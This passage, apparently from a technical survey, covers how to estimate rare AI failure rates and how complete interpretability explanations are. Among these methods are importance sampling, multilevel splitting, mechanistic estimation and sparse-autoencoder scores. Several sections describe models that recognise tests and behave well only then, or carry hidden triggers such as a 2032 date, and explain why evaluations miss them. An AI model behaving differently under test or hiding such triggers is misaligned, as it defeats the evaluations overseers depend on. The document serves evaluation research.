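Producing inputs from the remainder can also be difficult. If the only method is to draw ordinary inputs and discard those outside it, 3,000 useful inputs at *w* = 10⁻⁶ require three billion draws. For simple regions, Ray and Thakkar's tool, DiSE, generates the inputs directly. On 126 small test programs, it proved the exact rate for 59. Ordinary sampling gave a narrower interval for 62, so combining the methods is not always worthwhile. Combining them helps most when failures are rare and confined to a small region.

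### How the stated confidence can be wrong

Test prompts often come in families, such as 25 rewordings of one request, and a model that handles one rewording will probably handle the others. A common correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the size of a family and ρ is the correlation within it. For families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so the 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation and recommends that final reports use a statistical model of the correlation.

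The bound also depends on what the tester counts. In the Claude 2 test, Anthropic sampled five responses to each of the 328 prompts, 1,640 in total, but the report counted prompts with a harmful response. The interval of 0.33% to 3.09% therefore applies to prompts. Users receive individual responses, and the published figures don't show how many of the 1,640 were harmful.

Errors by an automatic grader change the rate itself. If the grader catches a share *s* of failures and wrongly flags a share *f* of safe answers, the corrected failure rate is

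(reported rate − *f*)/(*s* − *f*)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives an equivalent formula for accuracy. With *s* = 80% and *f* = 1%, a reported rate of 3% becomes 2.5% after correction. The correction works poorly for rare failures. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% would have a reported rate of 1.08%, and more than nine in ten flagged answers would be false alarms. If the tester had estimated *f* at 1.1% instead of 1%, the corrected rate would be negative. When failures are this rare, it is better for people to read the flagged answers.

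Reading the outputs that the grader flagged doesn't reveal the failures it missed. If a tester estimates *s*, the share of failures the grader catches, by giving it 20 known failures and it catches 16, the 95% lower bound on *s* is only about 60%. Finding no failures in *n* runs then supports a bound of 5/*n* instead of 3/*n*, with a combined confidence of 90%. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) found that language models acting as graders often missed harmful answers, while a specialised classifier tended to flag too many. These errors can also change which attack looks strongest. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after a correction for false alarms.

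Checking the results repeatedly gives a bad model extra chances to pass. Suppose a tester wants to rule out a failure rate of 10⁻³ and plans to stop after 3,000 clean runs. If a failure occurs, the tester continues to 4,750 runs and accepts one failure. If there are more, the tester continues to 6,300 runs and accepts two. Each rule alone would pass a model with a true rate of 10⁻³ about 5% of the time, but the chance that it passes at one of the three points is about 9%. Ray and Thakkar avoid this with confidence sequences, which are intervals made wide enough to hold simultaneously for every number of runs, so the tester can stop at any time.

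Testing successive versions of a model causes a similar problem. If a developer tests five versions, each in 3,000 runs on fresh prompts, and every version has a failure rate of 10⁻³, the chance that at least one version shows no failures is about 23%. Reusing the same prompts can be worse, because the developer may have fixed only the failures on those prompts.

A model that recognises tests can invalidate the result. Suppose it recognises 99% of test prompts and always answers them safely, but behaves normally on the rest. Only about 30 of 3,000 clean runs are evidence of how it behaves in real use, so the upper bound is about 10% instead of 0.1%. If it recognises every test prompt, the results give no bound on its failure rate in real use, and a longer test of the same kind would not help. Testers can make recognition harder by using prompts from real conversations, but they can't tell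 from a clean result whether they have succeeded.

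## Estimating failure probabilities too small to observe

A test of 3,000 runs without a failure can't distinguish a failure rate of one in a million from one in a trillion. For the chatbot with a billion queries a day, that is the difference between 1,000 failures a day and about one every three years. To estimate such rates, a tester needs more information than a count of failures, such as which inputs are dangerous, how close the successful runs came to failing, or how the network computes its output. If that information is incomplete, the estimate can be far too low even when its calculated error is small.

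### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the tester draws inputs from a distribution in which failures are common and then corrects for having done so. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability of an input *x* in real use and *Q*(*x*) its probability in the test. Let *f*(*x*) be 1 if the network fails on *x* and 0 if it doesn't. After *n* test runs, the estimated failure rate is

(1/*n*) × Σ *f*(*xᵢ*) × *P*(*xᵢ*)/*Q*(*xᵢ*), summed over the runs

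If an input is a thousand times more common in the test than in real use, a failure on it counts as a thousandth of a failure. Over many repetitions of the test, the estimates average out to the true rate *p*, provided that *Q*(*x*) is above zero for every input that occurs in real use and makes the network fail. The variance of the estimate is

(1/*n*) × (Σ *f*(*x*) × *P*(*x*)²/*Q*(*x*) − *p*²), summed over all possible inputs

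For example, suppose one real prompt in a million asks about a certain poison, and a chatbot answers half of those prompts dangerously. Its failure rate is 5 × 10⁻⁷. If the tester makes half of the test prompts about the poison, the ratio *P*/*Q* for these prompts is 10⁻⁶/0.5 = 2 × 10⁻⁶. About 250 of 1,000 runs fail, so the estimate is 250 × 2 × 10⁻⁶/1,000, which equals the true failure rate. The relative standard error is 5.5%. Ordinary sampling would need about 670 million runs for the same precision.

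Suppose the chatbot also fails on every prompt in a rare dialect, which makes up one real prompt in 100,000. The true failure rate is 1.05 × 10⁻⁵, or 21 times the estimate. If the test prompts never include the dialect, no number of runs will reveal the error. If one test prompt in ten million is in the dialect, the formula is correct on average but still misleading. A test of 1,000 runs has a 1 in 10,000 chance of including such a prompt, and if it does, the estimate jumps to about 10%. Nearly every other test gives about 5 × 10⁻⁷ with a calculated error of 5.5%. The calculated error is this small because the tester calculates it from the failures that occurred in the test.

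Mixing ordinary prompts into the test helps a little. If they make up a tenth of the test, the ratio *P*/*Q* can't exceed 10, so a single failure distorts the estimate less. But 1,000 runs then include only about 100 ordinary prompts, and even if none of them fails, the rule of three only bounds the rate of overlooked kinds of failure at about 3%.

### A benchmark with known answers

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tests estimation methods on events whose true probabilities are known. In each event, a small language model gives a particular token the highest score on a random input. The token stands in for a harmful output. Wu and Hilton defined eight distributions of random text, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or Spanish words, and ran each of three models on 2³² (4.3 billion) inputs from each distribution to find the true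 frequencies. They then picked 256 tokens with frequencies between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ and allowed each estimation method only 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs, too few to expect a given token to get the highest score even once.

Wu and Hilton tried two forms of importance sampling, both using gradients, which measure how strongly each input token affects the target token's score. One method samples each input token independently, favoring tokens that raise the score. The other changes the input one token at a time in a random walk, so it can also find tokens that raise the score only in combination. The independent method did better on the smaller models and the random walk on the larger ones. Both did better than two methods that extrapolate from the model's internal values, called activations.

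The scoring rule was *r* − ln *r* − 1, where *r* is the true probability divided by the estimate, and lower scores are better. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, and one ten times too high scores 1.4. The score is undefined for an estimate of zero, which several methods often returned, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's results with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that this adjustment is impossible in practice because the true probabilities would be unknown.

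Importance sampling also has to find inputs that cause the failure, which can be impossible. Wu and Hilton describe a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that turns any input into 256 scrambled bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output, so a search would estimate that output's probability as zero. Treating the output as random gives a sensible estimate of 2⁻²⁵⁶.

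*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a more worrying case, in which a model behaves well until it believes the year is 2032. A tester could try to trigger the bad behavior by changing the dates in some newspaper articles, but a capable model might notice other inconsistencies and continue to behave well.

### Harm rates from 500 samples

Chatbots usually choose their tokens at random, so a model can answer the same prompt safely thousands of times and then harmfully. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked the highest-scoring token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it chose tokens at random and answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them.

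To estimate these probabilities with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues made an unsafe version of each model by adding a fixed vector to its activations, which made it less likely to refuse. They sampled answers from the unsafe version and weighted each harmful one by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the unsafe one. They also mixed in some of the original model's behaviour, so that every answer the original could give remained possible. The estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary answers but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They report that 500 samples are enough to estimate a harm rate of about 10⁻⁴.

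The comparison is weakest at these low rates. A harmful answer with a probability of 10⁻⁴ appears on average once in 10,000 samples, and a single appearance is consistent with any rate from 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.6 × 10⁻⁴ at 95% confidence. Angell and colleagues also excluded requests for which none of the 10,000 answers was harmful. This would exclude 37% of requests with a true rate of 10⁻⁴, and the measured rates for the rest would be 58% too high on average. Near 10⁻⁴, the comparison can therefore confirm little more than the rough size of an estimate.

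Small changes in a request's wording affected the estimated harm rate much more than sampling error did. For one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimated rate for Microsoft's Phi-4 was 5 × 10⁻¹². The most harmful of 25 rewordings had a rate of 1.5 × 10⁻³, which is 300 million times as high. The lower figure is too small to check by ordinary sampling, and it could be far too low if the original model has a way of answering harmfully that the unsafe version rarely uses.

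### Extrapolating from the observed tail

Even when no run fails, some come closer to failing than others. A tester can fit a curve to the results and extend it to the point of failure. Suppose a classifier's margins on 1,000 random images have an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, and appear to follow a normal distribution. Under that distribution, the probability of a negative margin is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. At 95% confidence, sampling error in the average and standard deviation could change this estimate by about a factor of three in either direction.

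But if one image in 10,000 comes from a damaged camera and always fails, the true failure rate is about 350 times the estimate. A sample of 1,000 images will contain no such image about 90% of the time, so the fit will usually look fine.

Wu and Hilton ran into a similar problem. Hilton says a normal curve fitted to the models' token scores didn't describe the tails well. Their better method, quadratic logit decomposition, splits the activations from each run into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. From 65,536 runs, this makes 4.3 billion artificial results, and a sorting trick avoids having to check each one. The method assumes the two parts are independent. Parulekar and Liu found that its estimates were mostly too high, especially for the rarest tokens. Its estimates can also be too low if failures occur only when both parts are extreme together, because recombining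 the parts breaks up the pairs that cause failures.

Extrapolation can also forecast how bad the worst case will be once a model has many more users. Angell and colleagues describe work by Jones and colleagues (2025) that does this with extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. Jones and colleagues needed the probability of a harmful answer to each test prompt. Estimating it by sampling would have taken a lot of computation, so they used the probability of one fixed, handwritten harmful answer instead. This can understate the risk, since a model can phrase the same harmful content in many other ways.

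Angell and colleagues replace the handwritten answer with their own estimates. If a share *F* of prompts have a harm rate at or below some limit, the chance that at least one of *n* new prompts exceeds it is 1 − *Fⁿ*. For 1,000 new prompts, that chance is 63% if *F* is 99.9% but 10% if *F* is 99.99%, so the forecast depends heavily on the few worst prompts in the test. If no test prompt exceeds the limit, the observed *F* is 100% and the forecast is zero for any *n*, unless the forecaster fits a curve to extend the tail.

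Angell and colleagues used the results for 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the results for the other 70%, and the predictions were close. However, all the rewordings came from the same 309 requests, and a random split leaves versions of most requests in both groups. This is good evidence that the predictions work for new wordings, but weaker evidence that they work for new subjects.

### Multilevel splitting

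Multilevel splitting reaches a rare event through a chain of less rare ones. If an event has six stages, and one in ten cases at each stage goes on to the next, its probability is 10⁻⁶. To use this, a tester needs a score for how severe each result is, such as the length of a runaway answer. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run 1,000 random inputs and keep the 100 with the highest severity.
2. Copy these inputs and make small random changes until there are 1,000 again, rejecting any change that lowers the severity below the level of the original 100.
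3. Repeat until enough of the inputs cause a failure.
4. Multiply together the shares of inputs that reached each level.

If the inputs at each level were independent, about 6,000 runs would measure a probability of 10⁻⁶ with a relative error of 23%. Ordinary sampling would need 19 million runs for the same error. The actual error with 6,000 runs is larger because copies of the same input resemble one another.

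Splitting works only if failures have warning signs. Hilton's model that fails only in 2032 may have none, because it behaves equally well in every other year. Almost certainly, none of the first 1,000 inputs will trigger that failure, and the later levels will focus on whatever milder misbehaviour scored highest. Repeated runs would give similar estimates, which would look precise even though they missed the 2032 failure.

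Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) applied splitting to chatbots in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, using a system called RARETRAP. It needs only the chatbot's answers, so it also works on commercial models. The rare events were answers of at least 20,000 tokens and answers that repeat themselves almost entirely. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the successive length thresholds were 878, 1,719, 8,118 and 20,000 tokens. After 3,700 runs, the estimated probability of an answer reaching 20,000 tokens was 3.35 × 10⁻⁴.

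Eshra and colleagues checked RARETRAP against ordinary sampling in four cases, running it five times in each. In each case, the average estimate was within the 95% interval from ordinary sampling. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities these comparisons covered and describe much smaller estimates as unvalidated.

The choice of prompts affects these estimates more than sampling error does. RARETRAP uses a helper language model to turn random numbers into 40-token prompts, which don't resemble ordinary questions. The estimated probability that Qwen3.8-27B would give a repetitive answer was 5.0% with one helper model and 0.09% with another. Eshra and colleagues say their figures are suitable for comparing models under the same prompts but don't show how often users will see these failures.

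Parulekar and Liu apply splitting to activations instead of prompts. They record a model's final activations on random inputs, fit a heavy-tailed distribution to them, and move step by step towards activations that give the target token the highest score. Their method doesn't have to search for a real input, a search that often made importance sampling return zero for the rarest tokens. But some of the activations the method reaches may not correspond to any possible text.

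On Wu and Hilton's benchmark, with underestimates and overestimates counted about equally, the new method beat all earlier ones on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with the best of them on the two-layer model. Some estimates were still far too low, mainly because the fitted distribution had the wrong tails. Depending on the method, errors varied between tokens by 0.6 to 3.1 orders of magnitude (factors of about 4 to more than 1,000). Repeated runs on the same token varied much less, so someone who judged the error by repeating the estimate would have underestimated it.

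Even the values this benchmark treats as true are uncertain. Parulekar and Liu calculate that a token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ should appear about four times in Wu and Hilton's 4.3 billion samples, so its measured frequency has a relative error of 48%.

### The matching sampling principle

A mechanistic estimate comes from the network's weights instead of from sampled runs. The Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did their work, wants to use such estimates to find catastrophic behaviour that no test has triggered. Its central conjecture is the matching sampling principle, which the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* sets out. According to this principle, every type of network has an estimator, and every individual network has an explanation of its structure that takes up about as much space as its weights or less. Given the explanation and any tolerance parameter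 ε, the estimator can calculate the network's average output under three conditions:

- **Time:** it takes about as long as running the network 1/ε² times.
- **Error:** its average squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output.
- **Method:** it is mechanistic, which means that it never assumes that untested inputs behave like tested ones.

Ordinary sampling meets the conditions on time and error with 1/ε² samples, so the conjecture is that a mechanistic method can always do as well. The tolerance ε only sets the accuracy and isn't derived from a decision. Halving it halves the permitted error and quadruples the permitted time. The full statement averages the error over many related questions about the same network, because otherwise the explanation could contain the answer.

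An estimator that only matched the accuracy of ordinary sampling would not be enough for rare failures. If a network fails with probability 10⁻⁶ and ε is 0.01, the permitted error is about 10⁻⁵, ten times the failure rate. The centre expects an estimator that can match sampling on every network to do much better on trained networks, because they have more structure to exploit.

A mechanistic estimate can be too low if the explanation leaves something out. The centre describes a case in which a simple argument suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the output is 1 on all 100 inputs that the estimator checks. With 2ⁿ possible inputs, the estimator should return 100/2ⁿ, because the explanation gives no reason to think that the other inputs are similar. If an output of 1 means failure and the network always fails, this estimate is almost zero, even though a tester who ran the same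 100 inputs would notice the problem immediately.

### Cumulant propagation

The centre's main success so far is a method for networks with random weights, that is, networks before any training. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimate the average output of such a network when its inputs follow a normal distribution. Their method, cumulant propagation, describes the activations in each layer by a list of statistics called cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the averages, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Higher orders measure how far the activations depart from a normal distribution, for which they are all zero. The method has four steps:

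1. **Describe the inputs.** Each input has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and all other cumulants are zero.
2. **Apply the weights.** Each unit adds up its inputs multiplied by weights, and an exact formula gives the cumulants of the sums. With two inputs and weights of 0.6 and 0.8, the variance of the sum is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.
3. **Apply the activation function.** The method approximates it by a series of polynomials and cuts the series short. For the unit in step 2, ReLU changes the average from 0 to 0.40 and the variance from 1 to 0.34.
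4. **Repeat for each layer.** The method discards cumulants above a chosen order *K*. The averages in the last layer are the estimate.

Discarding the higher orders works because different units in a wide random network are only weakly correlated, and the correlations shrink as the width *n* grows. The terms that relate a unit to itself don't shrink, so Wu and colleagues calculate them more carefully. The average squared error then falls in proportion to 1/*nᴷ*, whereas widening the network doesn't reduce the error without this correction.

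For a network of width *n*, one run takes about *n*² operations per layer. Sampling with an error of ε takes about 1/ε² runs, or *n*²/ε² operations, while the best version of cumulant propagation takes about *n*/ε² operations. For a width of 1,000 and an error of 0.001, sampling would take 10¹² operations and cumulant propagation 10⁹, ignoring constant factors. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions, a fixed number of layers and an error no larger than about 1/*n*. The error bound is an average over random weights, so the error for a particular network can be larger.

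Wu and colleagues tested their method on ReLU networks of width 256, treating an estimate from 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) samples as the true value. On networks with two hidden layers, the best versions had a squared error about 1,000 times smaller than sampling did for the same number of operations. With four hidden layers, the error was 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The method often takes longer to run than sampling because nobody has optimised the code yet.

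Wu and colleagues compared cumulant propagation with other ways of estimating how often a unit's value exceeds a high threshold. They allowed about as much computation as *N* = 5,695 sampling runs, too few to measure probabilities much below 1/*N*, or 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. At probabilities 100 times lower than 1/*N*, cumulant propagation had a relative error of less than 30%. It remained better than the alternatives until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower than 1/*N*.

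These results don't carry over to trained networks, because training can make particular high-order cumulants large and the method would discard them. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the Alignment Research Center proposes giving the estimator advice about which cumulants to keep, and updating that advice at each step of training. The center expects this to be much harder than handling random networks.

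### Three conditions and a shared cause

The centre illustrates the value of structure with a detector that reports a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold. Each condition has a probability of 10⁻⁶, so if they are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Finding one by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but about three million are enough to roughly estimate the three probabilities separately.

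The calculation depends entirely on independence. Suppose there is also a shared cause, such as a particular phrase in the prompt, that has a probability of 10⁻⁹ and triggers all three conditions:

| Probability | Independent conditions | With the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Each condition | 10⁻⁶ | 1.001 × 10⁻⁶ |
| A second condition, given that one holds | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ |
| All three conditions | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻⁹ |

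Each condition becomes only 0.1% more likely, but the catastrophe becomes a billion times more likely. Measuring the separate probabilities more precisely is a poor way to discover this, because detecting a 0.1% change in a probability of 10⁻⁶ takes about 10¹² runs, a thousand times as many as seeing all three conditions hold together once.

Testing for the dependence directly is much easier. If the tester can generate inputs that satisfy one condition, in the same proportions as in real use, a few thousand of them should include some that also satisfy the other two. If the conditions were independent, there would almost certainly be none.

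Knowing how each pair of conditions is related isn't enough either. An estimator that used the exact averages and covariances but discarded the third-order cumulant would give a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is more than 300,000 times too low. Although the discarded term is only 10⁻⁹, it makes up almost all of the true probability. Without any information about dependence, the only safe upper bound is the probability of a single condition, about 10⁻⁶.

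### Objections to the programme

One of several objections to this programme from a former researcher at the centre is that the relevant dependence may exist in the world and not in the network. If a prompt that is rude, false and irrelevant triggers a catastrophe, the probability of such a prompt depends on how people write, which nobody can read from the weights. The centre held that its estimates only need to reflect what the model "knows" about such correlations, but the critic could not establish what "knows" means here.

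*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a later account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, instead accepts learning about real inputs from samples, but still calls for a mechanistic analysis of the model. The reason given is that training may have shaped the model to deceive its testers, whereas nobody has shaped the world that way. This is reasonable for common correlations in the inputs, but a shared cause with a probability of 10⁻⁹ would probably not appear in the samples.

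The critic also doubts that anyone can describe a distribution of realistic inputs that includes the dangerous ones. Hilton suggests randomising any details the tester can't get right. A tester who doesn't know who will be president in 2032 could insert many names, so that the model treats at least some of the documents as real. The estimator would then have to detect the danger without being given a convincing document.

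Some triggers are too rare for even these estimates to reveal. For example, a model could behave well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. Any distribution a tester can sample from would give those factors a negligible probability, so even a perfect estimate of the failure probability would be close to zero. Hilton proposes that a tester might describe a distribution without being able to sample from it, such as all inputs for which a cryptographic function returns a long string of zeros. No existing method can use such a description for a trained language model.

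The most basic objection is that the problem may be too hard. The critic asks how anyone could estimate the probability that a chatbot, given ten random words, writes a long answer ending in a specific death threat. The answer could reach that threat in countless ways, and if the chatbot can search the web, the probability also depends on what it finds. The critic adds that in Wu and Hilton's experiments, the methods closest to the centre's approach performed worse than importance sampling.

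The centre's later account says that the critique appeared before much of the current research and presents the algorithm for random networks as a major success, but it doesn't answer these objections one by one. It also acknowledges that the centre doesn't fully understand any non-trivial example of finding structure in a network and using it in an estimate, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". The work on random networks is progress, but it leaves the objections about trained models and real prompts largely unanswered.

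### When an order of magnitude is precise enough

A tenfold error in an estimated failure rate doesn't change the decision if the estimate is 1,000 times below the limit. If the estimate is only three times below the limit, the tester needs a better estimate, or the developer needs a safer system.

The best method depends on whether overestimates or underestimates are worse. When Parulekar and Liu penalised underestimates heavily, quadratic logit decomposition beat their own method because it tended to overestimate. A tester deciding whether to release a dangerous system might prefer that bias, while one deciding which of a thousand warnings to investigate first might prefer the less biased method.

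Precision also matters more for some inputs than for others. Suppose one prompt in a thousand has a harm rate of 1% and the rest have a rate of 10⁻⁷. The average rate is about 10⁻⁵, almost all of it from the one bad prompt. If the estimates for the other 999 were ten times too low, correcting them would raise the average by about 10%. If the tester left out the bad prompt, the estimated average would be about 100 times too low.

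A tenfold allowance has to cover overlooked failures as well as sampling error, and no formula gives the probability of the overlooked failures. Testers can look for gaps by building a rare failure of known probability into a copy of the model and checking whether the method finds it. They can also compare the estimate with a bound that doesn't depend on the method's assumptions. Suppose splitting gives an estimate of 10⁻⁹, and three million ordinary runs produce no failures, which limits the rate to about 10⁻⁶ with 95% confidence. The ordinary runs are enough to support a release if the highest acceptable rate is 10⁻⁶, but if it is 10⁻⁸, the decision depends on whether splitting has missed a way the model can fail.

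## How much of a network's behaviour an explanation must account for

If researchers knew how a network computes its answers, they could look for failures that no test has triggered. So far, their explanations of large networks are incomplete, and they use a score, such as "99% of the loss recovered", to report how complete each one is. Whether 99% is enough depends on what the score measures and on what the other 1% could contain.

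### Scores for activations

Many current explanations use sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a separate network that rewrites an activation vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, as a sum of features from a much longer list. Most features are off at any one time. Researchers hope each feature stands for something a person can name, such as French text or a mention of a dog. The sum of the active features, called the reconstruction, rarely matches the original vector exactly.

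The simplest score is the share of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction)/(variance of the activations)

This treats all parts of an activation alike, whether or not the network uses them. Loss recovered instead measures the effect on the network's predictions. A language model's loss on a token is −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability the model gave to that token beforehand. The unit is the nat, and a loss of 3 nats means a probability of about 5%. Researchers put the reconstruction in place of the original activation, run the rest of the network, and calculate

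(*L*(baseline) − *L*(reconstruction))/(*L*(baseline) − *L*(original))

where each *L* is an average loss. For the baseline, they delete the activation's information, which they call ablation. Zero ablation, which *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses, replaces the activation with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with its average over many inputs.

The baseline can change the score a lot. Suppose a model's loss is 3.0 nats, and 3.3 with the SAE's reconstruction. If zero ablation raises the loss to 13, the SAE recovers 97% of the gap. If mean ablation raises it only to 6, the same SAE recovers 90%. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that studies use different baselines and that the scores need to be interpreted separately. The extra loss of 0.3 nats doesn't depend on the baseline, so a report should include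 it.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports high loss recovered scores, from 0.982 to 0.997, on Google's Gemma-2-2B. One SAE scored 0.995 with a hundredth of the training data used for another that scored 0.997. But these SAEs used about 1,000 to 2,000 features at a time, which makes for a long explanation, and loss recovered doesn't measure length.

### Scores for circuits

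The most studied circuit is in GPT-2. It completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues, who found it in 2023, kept the circuit, ablated everything else and measured how far the model still preferred "Mary" to "John":

faithfulness = (score for "Mary" − score for "John", circuit only)/(the same difference, full model)

The result was 87%. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) repeated the measurement with small changes. They ablated connections instead of whole components, used activations from another prompt instead of averages, or ablated at every position in the sentence. Some combinations gave scores above 100%, meaning that the circuit's output favours the right name more strongly than the full model's does, and others gave scores below 0%, where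 the circuit's output favours the wrong name.

The score also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's preference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 0.5. Dividing the averages gives 85%, but averaging the two percentages, 75% and 500%, gives 288%. Miller and colleagues found single prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent, so a circuit can have a good average score and still match the model on few individual prompts.

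The choice of ablation can even determine which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues also studied tiny transformers whose algorithms are known because a compiler wrote their weights. In one, a certain connection carries only the position of each token. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the connection belongs in the circuit. Replacing the activations with those from another prompt preserves it, because the positions are the same, so the connection is unnecessary. For some vision networks, Hadad and colleagues avoid relying on one replacement value by proving that the circuit agrees with the full network while the activations outside it vary over a continuous range.

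A faithful circuit can still leave out something important, such as a backup component that takes over when another fails. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested completeness. They removed the same components *K* from the circuit and from the full model, and compared how well each still did the task:

incompleteness = |*F*(circuit without *K*) − *F*(model without *K*)|

This should be small for every choice of *K*. If removing a component breaks the circuit but not the full model, the circuit is missing a backup, and a developer who disabled the circuit to remove a dangerous behaviour would fail. A circuit with 30 components has about a billion choices of *K*, so researchers test only some of them.

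A circuit that a task needs may still reveal little about that task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested six tasks on five models, using circuits made of attention heads and other large components. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit, depending on which of two methods they used to find the circuits. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23, where 1 means identical, while one method's circuits for different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their task, but they varied so much between examples that the neurons found in at least half of the examples' circuits made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit.

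### What the last 0.1% can hide

Suppose that ablation raises a model's loss by 3 nats, and that an explanation recovers 99.9% of this gap. It leaves 0.003 nats unexplained. Now suppose that the model also does something dangerous on one input in a million. The explanation misses this behaviour, which changes the loss on those inputs by 10 nats, a factor of about 22,000 in probability. Averaged over all inputs, the behaviour contributes

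10⁻⁶ × 10 = 0.00001 nats

The unexplained 0.003 nats could come from 300 different behaviours of this kind, or from a single one that occurs once in about 3,300 inputs.

The explanation would have to recover 99.9997% of the gap for the unexplained loss to be as small as this one behaviour's contribution. Researchers usually report the recovered fraction to three decimals, and this rounding can change the unexplained loss by 0.0015 nats, which is 150 times the contribution.

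Even a perfect score wouldn't show that an explanation covers the dangerous behaviour, because errors in an average can cancel. If the reconstruction improves the model's predictions elsewhere by 0.00001 nats, the explanation scores exactly 100% and still misses the behaviour. The behaviour may also be absent from the test data. A sample of 10,000 tokens has only a 1% chance of containing an event with a probability of one in a million per token.

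Measuring the loss only on the dangerous inputs would expose the gap, since the explanation is wrong by 10 nats there, but that requires knowing which inputs are dangerous. The alternative is to bound the effect of the unexplained part on every permitted input. Suppose that, according to the explanation, a model prefers a safe action to a harmful one by a margin of at least 0.5, and the unexplained part can provably change this margin by at most 0.2. The model then still prefers the safe action by at least 0.3, so the explanation is good enough even if it accounts for only half of the variance.

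Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, took a first step towards such bounds for language models. They considered all activations in a region around a sentence and variants of it that use synonyms. For the first layer of GPT-2, they proved that an SAE's reconstruction typically differs from the activation by less than 1 in every coordinate, which is about as much as the synonyms can change the activation. Both the bounds and the errors that attacks found were worse in later layers, so loose verification can't fully explain the worse bounds. Retraining an SAE to also minimise the bound lowered it by about 90%. These results cover one layer at a time, because verifiers can't yet handle the whole model, and they don't limit what the model will answer.

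### What sparse autoencoders leave out

Making SAEs larger helps, but with diminishing returns. In work from 2024, Engels, Smith and Tegmark, in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied this for Gemma 2 9B. As Shi and colleagues report it, their formula for the unexplained share of variance in one layer is

0.186 + 2.708 × *N*^(−0.317)

where *N* is the number of features:

| Features | Unexplained variance |
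|---|---|
| 16,384 | 31% |
| 1,048,576 | 22% |
| No limit | 19% |

Halving the part above the 19% floor takes about nine times as many features. Nobody has proved that the floor exists. It comes from extending the curve beyond the largest SAE, and a different method might get below it. Training Google's collection of more than 400 SAEs for the Gemma 2 models already took over 20% as much computation as training GPT-3.

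Newer models show a similar pattern. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports a residual error for Gemma 3 1B of 0.28 when an SAE may use 32 features at a time and 0.20 when it may use 128. For the 4-billion-parameter version, the error is 0.28 and 0.22. Using four times as many features therefore removes only about a quarter of the error. SAEs also scale differently from layer to layer, which *The Geometric Wall* (2026) connects to the geometry of the layers' activations.

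Engels and colleagues found that a linear formula applied to the original activation predicted 15–72% of the variance in the SAE error and 70–95% of the variance in its size, so the errors aren't random noise. Larger SAEs mostly had high error on the same passages as smaller ones. As SAEs grew, the part of the error that the formula couldn't predict stayed about the same size in the middle layers. This part worsened the model's predictions in proportion to its size.

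Theory offers two reasons why errors persist. First, some information may be spread evenly over many directions, while an SAE can use only a few features at once. According to *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026), an SAE that uses *K* features captures at most about *K* × ln(*n*)/*n* of the information spread over *n* directions, which is 3% for 32 features and 10,000 directions. Second, *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) shows that a feature can remain in the error however long the SAE is trained, if that feature varies widely while the SAE's existing features are off.

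A small share of the variance in a model's internal representations can have a large effect on its answers. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues (2026), who split a model's representation of a concept into two parts. One part was closely tied to the words the model was likely to produce and contained only 6–7% of the variance. When the researchers swapped this part for the same part of another concept, the other concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest. An SAE that lost only the small part would explain about 93% of the variance but miss most of what affected the answer. No outside group has yet replicated the experiment, which used proprietary models.

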